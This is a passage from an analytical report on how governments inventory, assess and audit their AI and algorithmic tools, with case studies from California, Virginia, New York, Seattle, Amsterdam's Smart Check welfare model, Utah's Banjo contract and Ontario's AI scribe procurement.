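An inventory entry can expose a weakness without measuring anything, as the CSRA entry does. Prisoners with the highest score, 5, cannot join the state's community reentry programs, and after release parole officers supervise them as "High Control" cases. A person who disputes an automated score has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record, because the prisons department cannot change the record. The entry doesn't show how often the records are wrong or how long a county takes to correct one, but a legislator can learn from it which office to ask.

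### Virginia's registry

Virginia's registry has a different purpose, because agencies use it to get approval for AI from VITA, the state's technology agency. JLARC reviewed the registry in November 2025 and called it "out of date and incomplete." VITA did not regularly update the status of uses, some agencies were unsure which uses to enter, and some had left uses out.

At the end of October, VITA had approved 90 of about 182 submissions, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*. At the legislative meeting on November 10, VITA said it had approved 112. Either it approved 22 more uses in ten days or the earlier figure was out of date.

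JLARC's staff also heard that agencies could get different answers to the same question from different teams at VITA. VITA has been setting up a central team to fix this, and its chief information officer told legislators that the program had made a lot of progress. Entries may also be missing because registering a use starts an approval process, which gives a busy agency a reason not to report a small tool.

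JLARC's few interviews found some AI uses missing from the inventory, but could not show how many are missing in total. JLARC did not say what the uses were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are transcription programs or something that affects people's benefits. California's procedure was not designed to find missing uses.

### New York's lists

New York City has been listing its tools for longer. A mayoral task force on automated decision systems argued from 2018 that the city's algorithms should not be black boxes, according to *The algorithmic city* (2026). The city has had to publish a yearly list since 2020. Its current law, Local Law 35, covers tools that use AI or similar data analysis, help make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests.

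New York City agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025, according to the Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Of the 58 agencies that took part in the latest round, 39 reported no tools.

Some of the growth comes from new software. For example, in February 2025 the child welfare agency began using a model that ranks families by the likelihood of a future finding of abuse or neglect. Some may come from better reporting. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), the office told agencies to count tools that create or edit information for the public in the 2024 list. The Commission on Racial Equity listed Adobe Express that year, which it used to make images for social media, but listed no tools the next year.

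The technology office told the city council in October 2024 that agencies had complied in full in all four years (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024). At the same hearing, it acknowledged that agencies certify their own submissions and that it could not independently verify all of them (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). As in California, full compliance meant that every agency had responded. State auditors following up in 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory, City & State reported.

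The city's law also forbids agencies from disclosing information that would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The police department reported three tools for 2025, one fewer than the year before, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has others.

The wide definition covers very different tools. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) described a list that includes both decades-old models for sending ambulance crews to the nearest hospital and recent versions of ChatGPT, and noted that critics call the list imperfect. The health department, which reports more tools than any other agency, has included software that lines up genetic sequences from wastewater to look for COVID-19 variants.

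The entries are more detailed than California's, but they also leave out how well the systems perform. The child welfare agency uses a model to pick about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra review, choosing those in which it predicts the greatest risk of severe harm to a child. According to the entry, the agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241, but the entry doesn't include the test results.

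New York State published its first inventory on December 30, 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that it listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. Zou compared the list with other public information and found several omissions. The motor vehicles department listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. According to state contract records, both the State Police and the homeland security department used Dataminr, a program that monitors for threats, but only homeland security listed it. The inventory also left out chatbots at seven or more county social services departments.

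This is a small, informal version of comparing two lists, and it found omissions that the state's technology office had not found. The office had published the inventory with a warning that it had not validated the entries. Its director, Dru Rai, told legislators that he thought the list was smaller than it should be, and guessed that agencies had withheld some programs for safety or privacy reasons. The rules allow that, but the office has not disclosed how many programs agencies withheld. The State Police would not say whether it had submitted anything.

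| List | Bodies in scope | Bodies with an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, first report | 204 | 0 | 0 |
| California, second report | 182 | 4 | 8 |
| New York State, 2025 | about 100 | 13 | 19 |
| New York City, 2025 | 58 | 19 | 86 |
| Virginia, October 2025 | 65 | not published | about 182 |

New York City is unlikely to have ten times as many automated systems as the state of California. The city asks about any tool that materially affects the public's interests, California asks about tools with legal or similarly significant effects, and Virginia asks about nearly every use of AI. Because the questions differ, comparing the inventory totals doesn't show which government uses more AI or reports it more honestly.

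### Registers in other countries

Dutch cities began earlier, and some of their lists are fuller. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes one municipality, under a fictitious name, that lists 18 systems in use, including a high-risk tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. That is three times California's number for a much smaller government. But a city's register covers only the city's own systems. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, objected that Amsterdam's left out those that the police and private companies ran within the city. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act has a similar limit. The act creates a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for policing, migration and border control in a section the public cannot see.

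National registers have the same weaknesses, even though much larger governments run them. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that Canada's first federal register lists 409 systems, but only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it, and many entries don't mention uncertainty or error. Das and Guha found that only the American federal inventory includes questions about appeals, and only the American and Dutch ones include questions about risks. They could match just nine systems between the Dutch national register, with 1,507 records, and a European catalogue with 168 Dutch records. The two-list formula would turn that into an implausible 28,000 or so Dutch systems, and the researchers warn that the sources define and name systems differently. The American inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025 and has more questions than any other,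 but agencies classify their own systems and must answer the questions about monitoring and appeals only for uses they class as high-impact. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 44 of them were no longer in the top category, and for most of those the agency gave no reason or only a stock sentence. PATTERN, a risk score for federal prisoners, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory, classed as high-impact by the Office of Justice Programs but not by the Bureau of Prisons.

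## What do impact assessments catch before a system is used?

The inventories in California and New York mostly record tools that officials already use. An impact assessment should come earlier, while the agency can still reject the tool or change it cheaply. Someone fills it in, often with the vendor's help, and someone else reads the answers and decides whether to go ahead.

### From a purchase request to a decision

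San José, California, reviews every technology purchase, so its privacy staff don't have to wait for a department to say that it is buying AI. Purchasing officers have a checklist for identifying it. According to the city's guidance, a product may count as AI if it uses data to make predictions or recommendations, if it augments or replaces human decisions, or if the company's marketing includes words such as "personalized" or "adaptive." The marketing question is crude, but officers can answer it by reading a brochure.

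Staff then estimate each proposal's risk, and only medium- and high-risk proposals go on to a full impact assessment. If the city approves a system, it can attach a data usage protocol that defines how staff may use the system. The city lists approved systems that affect the public in an online register and monitors the high-risk ones after launch.

San Jose's 2024 policy bans real-time biometric identification (recognizing people from their faces or bodies as they pass a camera), emotion analysis and social scoring, according to AGORA's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024). A reviewer should reject a proposal for a banned use at once, and can usually recognize one from the vendor's description of the product.

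It is hard to tell how often the review has stopped or changed a purchase. The register covers approved systems, so it would not show refusals or proposals that departments dropped after difficult questions. The usage protocols could show what conditions the city has set, but not what the vendor offered beforehand.

### What vendors tell the reviewers

In 2024 the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José leads, published the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form for vendors to complete during a purchase. On it, vendors describe what the system does, what data they trained it on, how well it performs, what biases it has, how it handles unusual cases and what conditions it works best under. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors worked on AI for San José, called the form critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

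The questions are good, but the answers often lack detail. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed fact sheets on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 fact sheets getting full marks on that item. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images." Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

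The vendors that did give numbers rarely explained them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. None of the vendors tested on a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products or repeat their results.

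The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry. Vendors told the researchers that they saw the sheets as a chance to win customers, but also worried about legal risk and about competitors reading their answers. The coalition mostly checks whether a sheet is complete and leaves each government to judge whether it is accurate.

A completed sheet may show less than a city eventually learns, because officials can ask follow-up questions in private. One city's privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. But a small city without a specialist may have only the sheet. One official told the researchers that she did not care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

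New York State's assessment duties, described earlier, come from the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act). They include testing, so an agency whose vendor supplied no performance results would have to run the tests itself or pay someone to do it. It is unclear whether any agency has published an assessment yet. Agencies post them on their own websites, and the state's incomplete inventory is an unreliable guide to which agencies to check.

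### Seattle's surveillance reports

Seattle has more experience with written assessments. Its 2017 surveillance ordinance requires an impact report on any city technology that meets its definition of surveillance. City staff write most of the report, and a volunteer panel, the Community Surveillance Working Group, adds an assessment of the technology's effects on privacy and civil liberties. The city council then votes on whether a department may buy the technology, or keep it if it is already in use.

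Much of this work came too late to catch problems before use. Seattle's original list contained 28 technologies that the city already used, and reviewing them took until 2024, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (Oron, 2023) reports that the council approved six police technologies unanimously at one meeting. The council approved the reports in every group listed in the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register*. The tools may all have been acceptable, or staff may have fixed the problems while drafting the reports. The council may also have been unwilling to take away tools the police relied on.

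Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied the process in 2019 and found that the responsible city staff did not consider any of the listed technologies algorithmic. Staff focused on privacy and the data each tool collected. But several of the tools used machine learning to read text or recognize faces, as Katell, Young and colleagues explained in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019).

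The City of San José, by comparison, gives license plate readers as an example of its use of AI. Calling them AI affects which questions people ask. A reviewer who thinks of a plate reader as a camera will ask how long the police keep the images, while one who thinks of it as AI will also ask how often it misreads plates. Seattle's police must now confirm that the system read a plate correctly before acting on it. This is sensible, but the technology department's 2025 account of the readers gives no error rate.

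The police expanded their plate readers from 11 vehicles to 360 in 2024, The Urbanist reported. The council had to approve the expansion as a "material update." But the ordinance does not require the working group to reassess privacy and civil liberties for an update, even one this large.

The working group had its best chance to affect a decision in 2024, when the police proposed street cameras and a real-time crime center, which brings camera feeds and police databases together on one screen. In July the group urged the city not to install the cameras, citing privacy and free speech. The council approved both the cameras and the center in October. The center opened in May 2025, and the council approved updates to both programs that September.

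More specific problems came out in 2026. Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, described two reports. Among their findings were that the center streamed traffic cameras without authorization and that federal agencies had access to the transportation department's camera data. In November the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, published an audit that the mayor had commissioned. Barnett, in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*, reported several of its findings:

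- The police said they kept footage for only five days, but this was an unwritten practice that they could stretch to 30 days without changing any policy.
- A rule limited the center to "serious and violent" crimes, but the police interpreted this to include misdemeanors of all kinds.
- The police told the auditors that when they searched for a person in a gray shirt and gray pants, the object-recognition software had found a pigeon.

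The working group's warnings now look reasonable, but they were too general to count as catching these faults. Some of the faults did not yet exist in 2024. The center could not stream an unauthorized camera before it opened, and nobody could know how the police would interpret "serious and violent" until they did. The missing rule on footage is easier to find, because a reviewer only has to ask for a copy of the policy.

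The auditors had some ties to the people they were auditing. Seattle's police chief sat on the Policing Project's advisory board until the city chose the project for the audit. Axon, which supplies the cameras, had also paid for the project's work on the company's AI ethics board between 2019 and 2022. The report was still critical and made 19 recommendations.

Mayor Katie Wilson paused the cameras' expansion in March to wait for the audit. On November 10 she decided to go ahead, subject to some of the auditors' requirements (Barnett, 2026, *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*). Days later the council was considering legislation to restrict the rollout (KIRO 7, 2026, *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout*).

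### Amsterdam's answers, question by question

Amsterdam assessed Smart Check far more thoroughly. The tool scored welfare applications and picked out those that city staff should investigate. The city published a summary of its assessments, and *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch Algorithm Register, includes an automatic English translation. The table lists the summary's main answers.

| Question | Amsterdam's answer | Can a reader check it? |
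|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Deciding which welfare applications need investigation | Yes, a reader can judge whether this is a proper aim |
| What data does it use? | Address, housing, past benefits, assets and income, in 15 data points | Partly, since the summary doesn't list all 15 |
| Does it treat groups equally? | More equally than staff do, on almost all sensitive characteristics | No, there are no figures |
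| Does it work? | It picks out suspect applications better than staff | No, there are no figures |
| Is it proportionate? | It leads to fewer needless investigations | No, there are no figures |
| Do people decide? | One employee checks the flag, another investigates and a third decides | Partly, since the steps are clear but not how often staff overrule the tool |
| How does the city manage risks? | Four assessments, plus monitoring during the pilot | Partly, since only the data protection assessment has a link |
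| How can an applicant object? | No answer | Yes, the omission is plain |

Readers could use this summary to argue about whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, but they have to take its performance claims on trust, and the city's own trial later contradicted them. The register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still included those claims when the city last changed it in September 2025, nearly two years after abandoning the tool.

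### The objections to Smart Check

The fullest account of the project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam began designing the tool in 2019. Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that using a model would let it investigate fewer people and find more real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

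The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose workings staff could follow. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postal codes. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the model.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee representing people who receive benefits, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones in every thousand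 applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members were too afraid of another scandal. They had some reason to be, since the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud. An algorithm had helped choose whom to suspect.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, argued that it could correct a bias against migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighborhoods. He added that nobody would easily notice.

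### What the tests found

Before putting its welfare fraud algorithm, Smart Check, into use, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes these tests and the journalists' own analysis. The city ran the journalists' calculations on its private data.

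The city needed a definition of fairness. It chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which is the product of two other numbers:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of those flags that are wrong

For the original model, Lighthouse's figures work out as follows:

Dutch applicants: 34.6% × 39.6% ≈ 13.7%

non-Dutch applicants: 53.0% × 33.3% ≈ 17.7%

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's definition, since they were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model would be biased against Dutch applicants under another definition.

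Fixing one gap tends to widen the other. If the city flags fewer non-Dutch applicants, it will mostly drop the doubtful cases, and an even smaller share of the remaining flags will be wrong. Lighthouse found that the gap in the share of wrong flags grew after the city's correction. Tests can measure each kind of unfairness, but someone has to decide which matters more. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said of such choices, "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox." The city reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear an equal share of them.

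The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that turned out not to deserve investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tried the reweighted model on live applications in 2023.

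| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had come back in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The training data may be part of the reason. More than half of those past cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people, so the model had learned to greatly overestimate how many applications needed investigating. Lighthouse thought a higher threshold for flagging would easily have prevented the excess investigations,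 but it had no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may explain some of the gap between women and men. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose, using invented figures, that half came from women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men. A gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. So the pilot does not prove that the model discriminated against women, but it did undermine the city's claim that the problem was solved.

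The accounts also disagree about how the city ran the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reported that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse reported that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that the model was no better than the staff comes from comparing the model with the staff's earlier results.

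De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he could not have justified a pilot of an algorithm with "enormous bias." The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam documented the original model's bias in 2022, before any journalist had the data, and stopped the tool after a limited trial. Rotterdam, which used a similar fraud model, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test for such bias. But Amsterdam had not checked for bias against people with children. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them, and that the reweighting had widened that gap.

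The same tests had also shown that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and stopping the pilot left that bias in place. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' bias, but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared in 2025.

### What a reader can find and what takes a trial

The Participation Council objected to Smart Check's purpose and got age removed from its data without needing a working model. San José's reviewers can reject a banned use by reading a product description. Anyone can notice that a form gives applicants no way to object, or that a limit on keeping footage isn't written down. Reviewers on a small budget should look for these faults first, because finding them takes little more than the documents and some persistence.

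However, reading could not have revealed whom Smart Check would wrongly flag. Three expert reviewers approved the project, and its bias appeared only when the city ran the model on real applications. The corrected model passed its test on past cases but then failed on new ones, so a city that ran only the first, cheaper test would have put the tool into full use.

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it could reweight the training data and show journalists several versions of the model, which buyers of vendor products often can't do. But the test that exposed the original bias required only the tool's flags, the applicants' characteristics and staff to reinvestigate the flagged cases. A city buying a similar product could run the same test if the vendor agreed to a trial before the contract became final.

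A trial also needs a standard that the city sets in advance. Amsterdam's team knew before it corrected the model that the project would end if the bias remained. Before the pilot, it had also decided to test whether the tool was fair and whether it performed better than the caseworkers. When the results were poor, the people who wanted to continue had to argue for more time.

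## What do auditors find when they check a vendor's claims?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check on live applications before relying on it, and dropped it when the results were poor. Utah's attorney general bought Live Time, software from a company called Banjo, without any such trial. Banjo said Live Time could detect crimes and emergencies as they happened by combining 911 calls, traffic cameras, social media and other sources. Nearly two years after the state awarded the contract, the state auditor reported that Live Time seemed to lack the artificial intelligence Banjo had advertised.

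### How Utah bought Live Time

The attorney general's office gave Banjo a first contract, worth $750,000, in November 2018 without competitive bidding. The office had to justify this by arguing that Banjo had no real competitors, and a staff member asked the company to help write the argument, according to emails that The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) obtained. The office did invite other bids for a five-year contract worth about $20.7 million, which it awarded in June 2019. Officials from four state bodies judged the bids.

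Banjo's most striking evidence was a 2018 drill in which police searched for a supposedly abducted child. A company executive later told a city council that a staff of 100 took eight hours to find the child, while Banjo's Live Time software took 27 seconds, according to VICE's *This Small Company Is Turning Utah Into a Surveillance Panopticon* (2020). The attorney general's office never checked the story. The auditor later pointed out that a skilled person using the software could have found the child without AI.

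When VICE asked for a real case in which Live Time had helped, the attorney general's office couldn't name one. Police departments that had signed up said they had not used it. The contract stayed in place until April 2020, when the news site OneZero reported that Banjo's founder, Damien Patton, had been involved with a Ku Klux Klan group as a teenager and had driven the car in a 1990 shooting at a Tennessee synagogue. Attorney General Sean Reyes then suspended the contract. Deseret News reported that the state had already paid more than $3 million.

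### What was left to examine

Reyes's office asked State Auditor John Dougall to check the software for racism and antisemitism, and to verify that Banjo had protected people's privacy as promised. Larsen (2020) reported in *Government contracts with Banjo could be on pause for months* that Dougall's office had never audited an algorithm for bias. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, told her that auditors would have to try to break the system, which would be hard without Banjo's cooperation. He later joined the advisory commission of technology, civil rights and police representatives that Dougall formed.

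Reviewers could not try to break Banjo's system because the company had stopped collecting Utah's data before the review began. The Utah State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021), a seven-page letter dated March 26, describes what Dougall's staff and the commission used instead.

| Evidence | What they learned from it | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Banjo's tender response, partly redacted | Banjo had promised to detect abductions, shootings and accidents live | Whether any version of the software had done so |
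| A company briefing in June 2020 | Live Time appeared to be a dashboard of data from Utah government sources | How it had behaved while agencies were connected |
| Banjo's own statement | It used no techniques that the industry would define as AI | Whether the code bore this out |
| Conversations with five 911 dispatch centers | Banjo had queried their databases directly | The connections, which no longer existed |
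| Storage settings and a screenshot of authorized users | Banjo restricted access and set data to delete within 36 hours | Whether staff had copied Utah's data to their own computers |
| Public information on the company's finances | Very little | Whether Patton still owned shares |

The main finding was that Banjo's tender response did not match the briefing. For example, Banjo said it had an agreement to gather data from Twitter, but the commission saw no Twitter data in Live Time. Dougall concluded that the attorney general's office should have verified the claims before buying. Other companies that might have been able to supply a dashboard lost to Banjo, which had promised much more.

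The review also found a security fault. Banjo's staff wrote the queries that pulled data from the dispatch centers and could, in theory, have changed them without the centers knowing. Banjo also held the keys to the encrypted connections. The auditors thought some centers had probably exposed more data than Banjo needed, possibly including sensitive personal information.

Reyes replied that Banjo was still building and testing the system when he suspended the contract. That may explain why features were missing, but the contract described "live artificial intelligence" that could analyze thousands of data sources at once. His office had also recommended that dispatch centers and police agencies open their systems to Banjo, even though the product didn't yet work.

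Both findings count as catches. Journalists had shown that nobody could point to a success, but the same would be true of a good product that the police had barely started using. They had not reported that the AI was missing. Still, the audit happened because of a story about something the founder did at 17. Reyes's office said it had already planned an audit for that spring but had given it a lower priority because of the pandemic. An audit then could have tested the system while it was still connected.

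### Does less algorithm mean less bias?

The auditor's press release, reproduced in Utah Policy's *State Auditor announces the release of a review of Banjo, Inc* (2021), states that Live Time "appeared to lack the algorithmic sophistication" that would have created a risk of discrimination. His letter contains no conclusion about bias. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *State auditors find that Banjo oversold its surveillance tech*, Dougall explained that bias usually gets in through machine learning, which Live Time didn't seem to use.

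This is a reasonable answer to the question Reyes had asked, because Patton's past views could not have shaped a sophisticated algorithm if there wasn't one. But the evidence was thin. Nobody outside the company seems to have looked at the code, and Banjo had a commercial reason to say it used AI in 2019 and a reason to deny it in 2020, when people suspected its AI of racism. The admission is still more believable than the sales pitch, because it suggested that the company had misled the state, and it fits what the commission saw at the briefing.

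The broader conclusion that Live Time posed little risk of discrimination doesn't follow, even if Banjo told the truth. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 street crimes a month, and cameras cover 40% of the streets in one and 10% in the other. A dashboard that only displays camera footage, without any machine learning, would show the police about 40 crimes in the first neighborhood and 10 in the second, so they might respond to four times as many in the first.

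Anne Boustead, who studies electronic surveillance at the University of Arizona, had made this point about Banjo to VICE a year before the audit came out. Dougall's own commission gave camera placement as an example of a biased data source. A Banjo executive had told a city council that the police had never been able to use the state's traffic cameras, so although the cameras were there before Banjo, Live Time would have brought any unevenness in their coverage into policing. The letter doesn't report any check of where the cameras were.

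Reyes then read the findings as more favorable than they were. He wrote that his office felt "validated" that privacy intrusion and racial or religious bias were not inherent in the system, and that the auditors had confirmed sensitive personal information was never shared. On privacy, the Utah State Auditor had written only that misuse was "much less likely" than people had feared.

### Twelve principles for the next purchase

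In February 2021, before the letter came out, the commission issued 12 principles for buying software that handles personal data, especially new technology from young companies. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong with Banjo.

| Principle | What happened with Banjo |
|---|---|
| 1. Share as little sensitive data as possible | Some dispatch centers exposed more than Banjo needed |
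| 2. Collect and keep as little as possible | Banjo said it kept most data for a day, but some for up to a week |
| 3. Make the vendor prove its claims | The attorney general's office did not verify them |
| 4. Rely on repeatable measurements, not anecdotes | The best-known evidence was one drill |
| 5. Have the vendor list security threats | Banjo controlled the keys to its connections |
| 6. Examine any AI in depth | Banjo said it used none |
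| 7. Have the vendor show that it protects privacy | Banjo said it removed people's identities, but gave few details of how |
| 8. Review the steps taken against discrimination | The auditors had no connected system to test |
| 9. Plan continuing checks | The state had put off its planned audit |
| 10. Require consent from people in the training data | Probably irrelevant if Banjo had trained no model |
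| 11. Vet the vendor's key people | State rules required no background checks |
| 12. Check the vendor's management and finances | Banjo did not document whether Patton still owned shares |

The third principle would probably have done the most good. One briefing was enough for the commission to see that the product didn't match the tender response. A buyer could have asked to rerun the drill with its own staff operating the product, even if Banjo had given it a more convincing demonstration than it gave an investigator. The eleventh principle responds most directly to the scandal, but it might not have helped at all. Reyes wrote that even a thorough criminal background check would not have revealed Patton's past, because the records were sealed or otherwise unavailable.

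The principles are advice, and there is little evidence that agencies follow them. The attorney general's office welcomed them, according to KSL's *Utah audit of Banjo deal highlights concerns with AI, government contracts* (2021), but that did not commit it to following them. That year the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 243* created a commission to review government technology that affects privacy, and a state privacy officer under the auditor. The bill appropriated no money. The privacy officer's work covered more than 1,600 government bodies, according to the Utah State Auditor's *SPO Annual Report* (2024). In 2025 the office also published templates for agencies, including notices for collecting personal data, but the templates are more useful for complying with privacy law than for finding out whether a product works. In 2026 the Utah Legislature moved support for the privacy commission from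 the auditor to the state's Office of Data Privacy.

The commission wrote a companion list of questions for agencies to put in their tenders, such as what data a vendor has on false positives and false negatives. A researcher could fairly easily check whether the principles changed anything by collecting Utah's software tenders from before and after February 2021 and counting how many include these or similar questions.

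### Ontario tested the products and approved them anyway

Ontario checked vendors' claims before approving them to sell AI scribes, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors, and health care providers have been able to buy from them since April 2025. Ontario Auditor General Shelley Spence examined the process in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026).

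In the first stage, vendors declared that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored vendors out of 530 points, and those with at least 371 passed. The table combines some of the categories.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
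| Security controls and documents | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |

The pass mark was 371 points, and no single criterion had a minimum score. A vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass with 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

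To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran them through their software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health organizations compared with the recordings. All 20 approved vendors' notes contained errors:

- Twelve tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
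- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found."
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

The report's chart for incomplete notes counts only the six tools that failed both tests, so a reader who skims it would think that 30% of the tools left things out. Another eleven tools failed one test, so 23 of the 40 notes were inadequate.

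These numbers don't show how often the tools make mistakes in a clinic, because the test used only two recordings and the software has changed since then. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted that the results apply to tools in use through the summer of 2025. The test may also have made the tools look more accurate than they were. Vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result.

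The evaluators had caught the errors during the purchase, and Spence's staff found them by reading the evaluators' comments. Ontario's test result counted for less than 4% of the score, and nobody had tested the product in Utah.

Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, objected that the errors had arisen only in testing and that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, CHCH reported. The audit did not examine notes from real appointments, so it doesn't prove harm to patients. But the test is the best available evidence of what the approved tools did, and the approval process did not require vendors to fix the errors before approval. Under the guidelines, doctors should check the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

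Supply Ontario refused to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. This is a fair reply on security and privacy, which made up 223 of the 530 points. It is much weaker on accuracy, because accuracy was worth 20 points and the mandatory stage relied on the vendors' own declarations. The agency agreed to set minimum scores and require bias test results in future purchases, and said it would consider live demonstrations.

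Many of the vendors' security claims also went unchecked. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment. The rules let vendors give a later date for sending documents, so some may have complied. Two doctors who use scribes, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' word was a more important finding than the invented notes. They noted that the Investigative Journalism Foundation had since caught an approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who don't exist. Spence's report doesn't mention the testimonials.

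### A face-matching test with 214 people

Spence's staff also reviewed a service that will let Ontarians prove their identity online by matching their faces on a live video. Interac, the vendor, had supplied two test reports. The 2022 report described its group of 214 people as "too small," and they did not represent Canada's population. A 2023 test of whether the software could detect fakes included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged either report.

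Such a test can reveal little. If a minority group made up 5% of the 214 people, it would have about 11 members. Even if the software wrongly rejected 24% of that group in the long run, it would still accept all 11 about one time in twenty. The audit therefore showed that the ministry could not know whether the service was biased.

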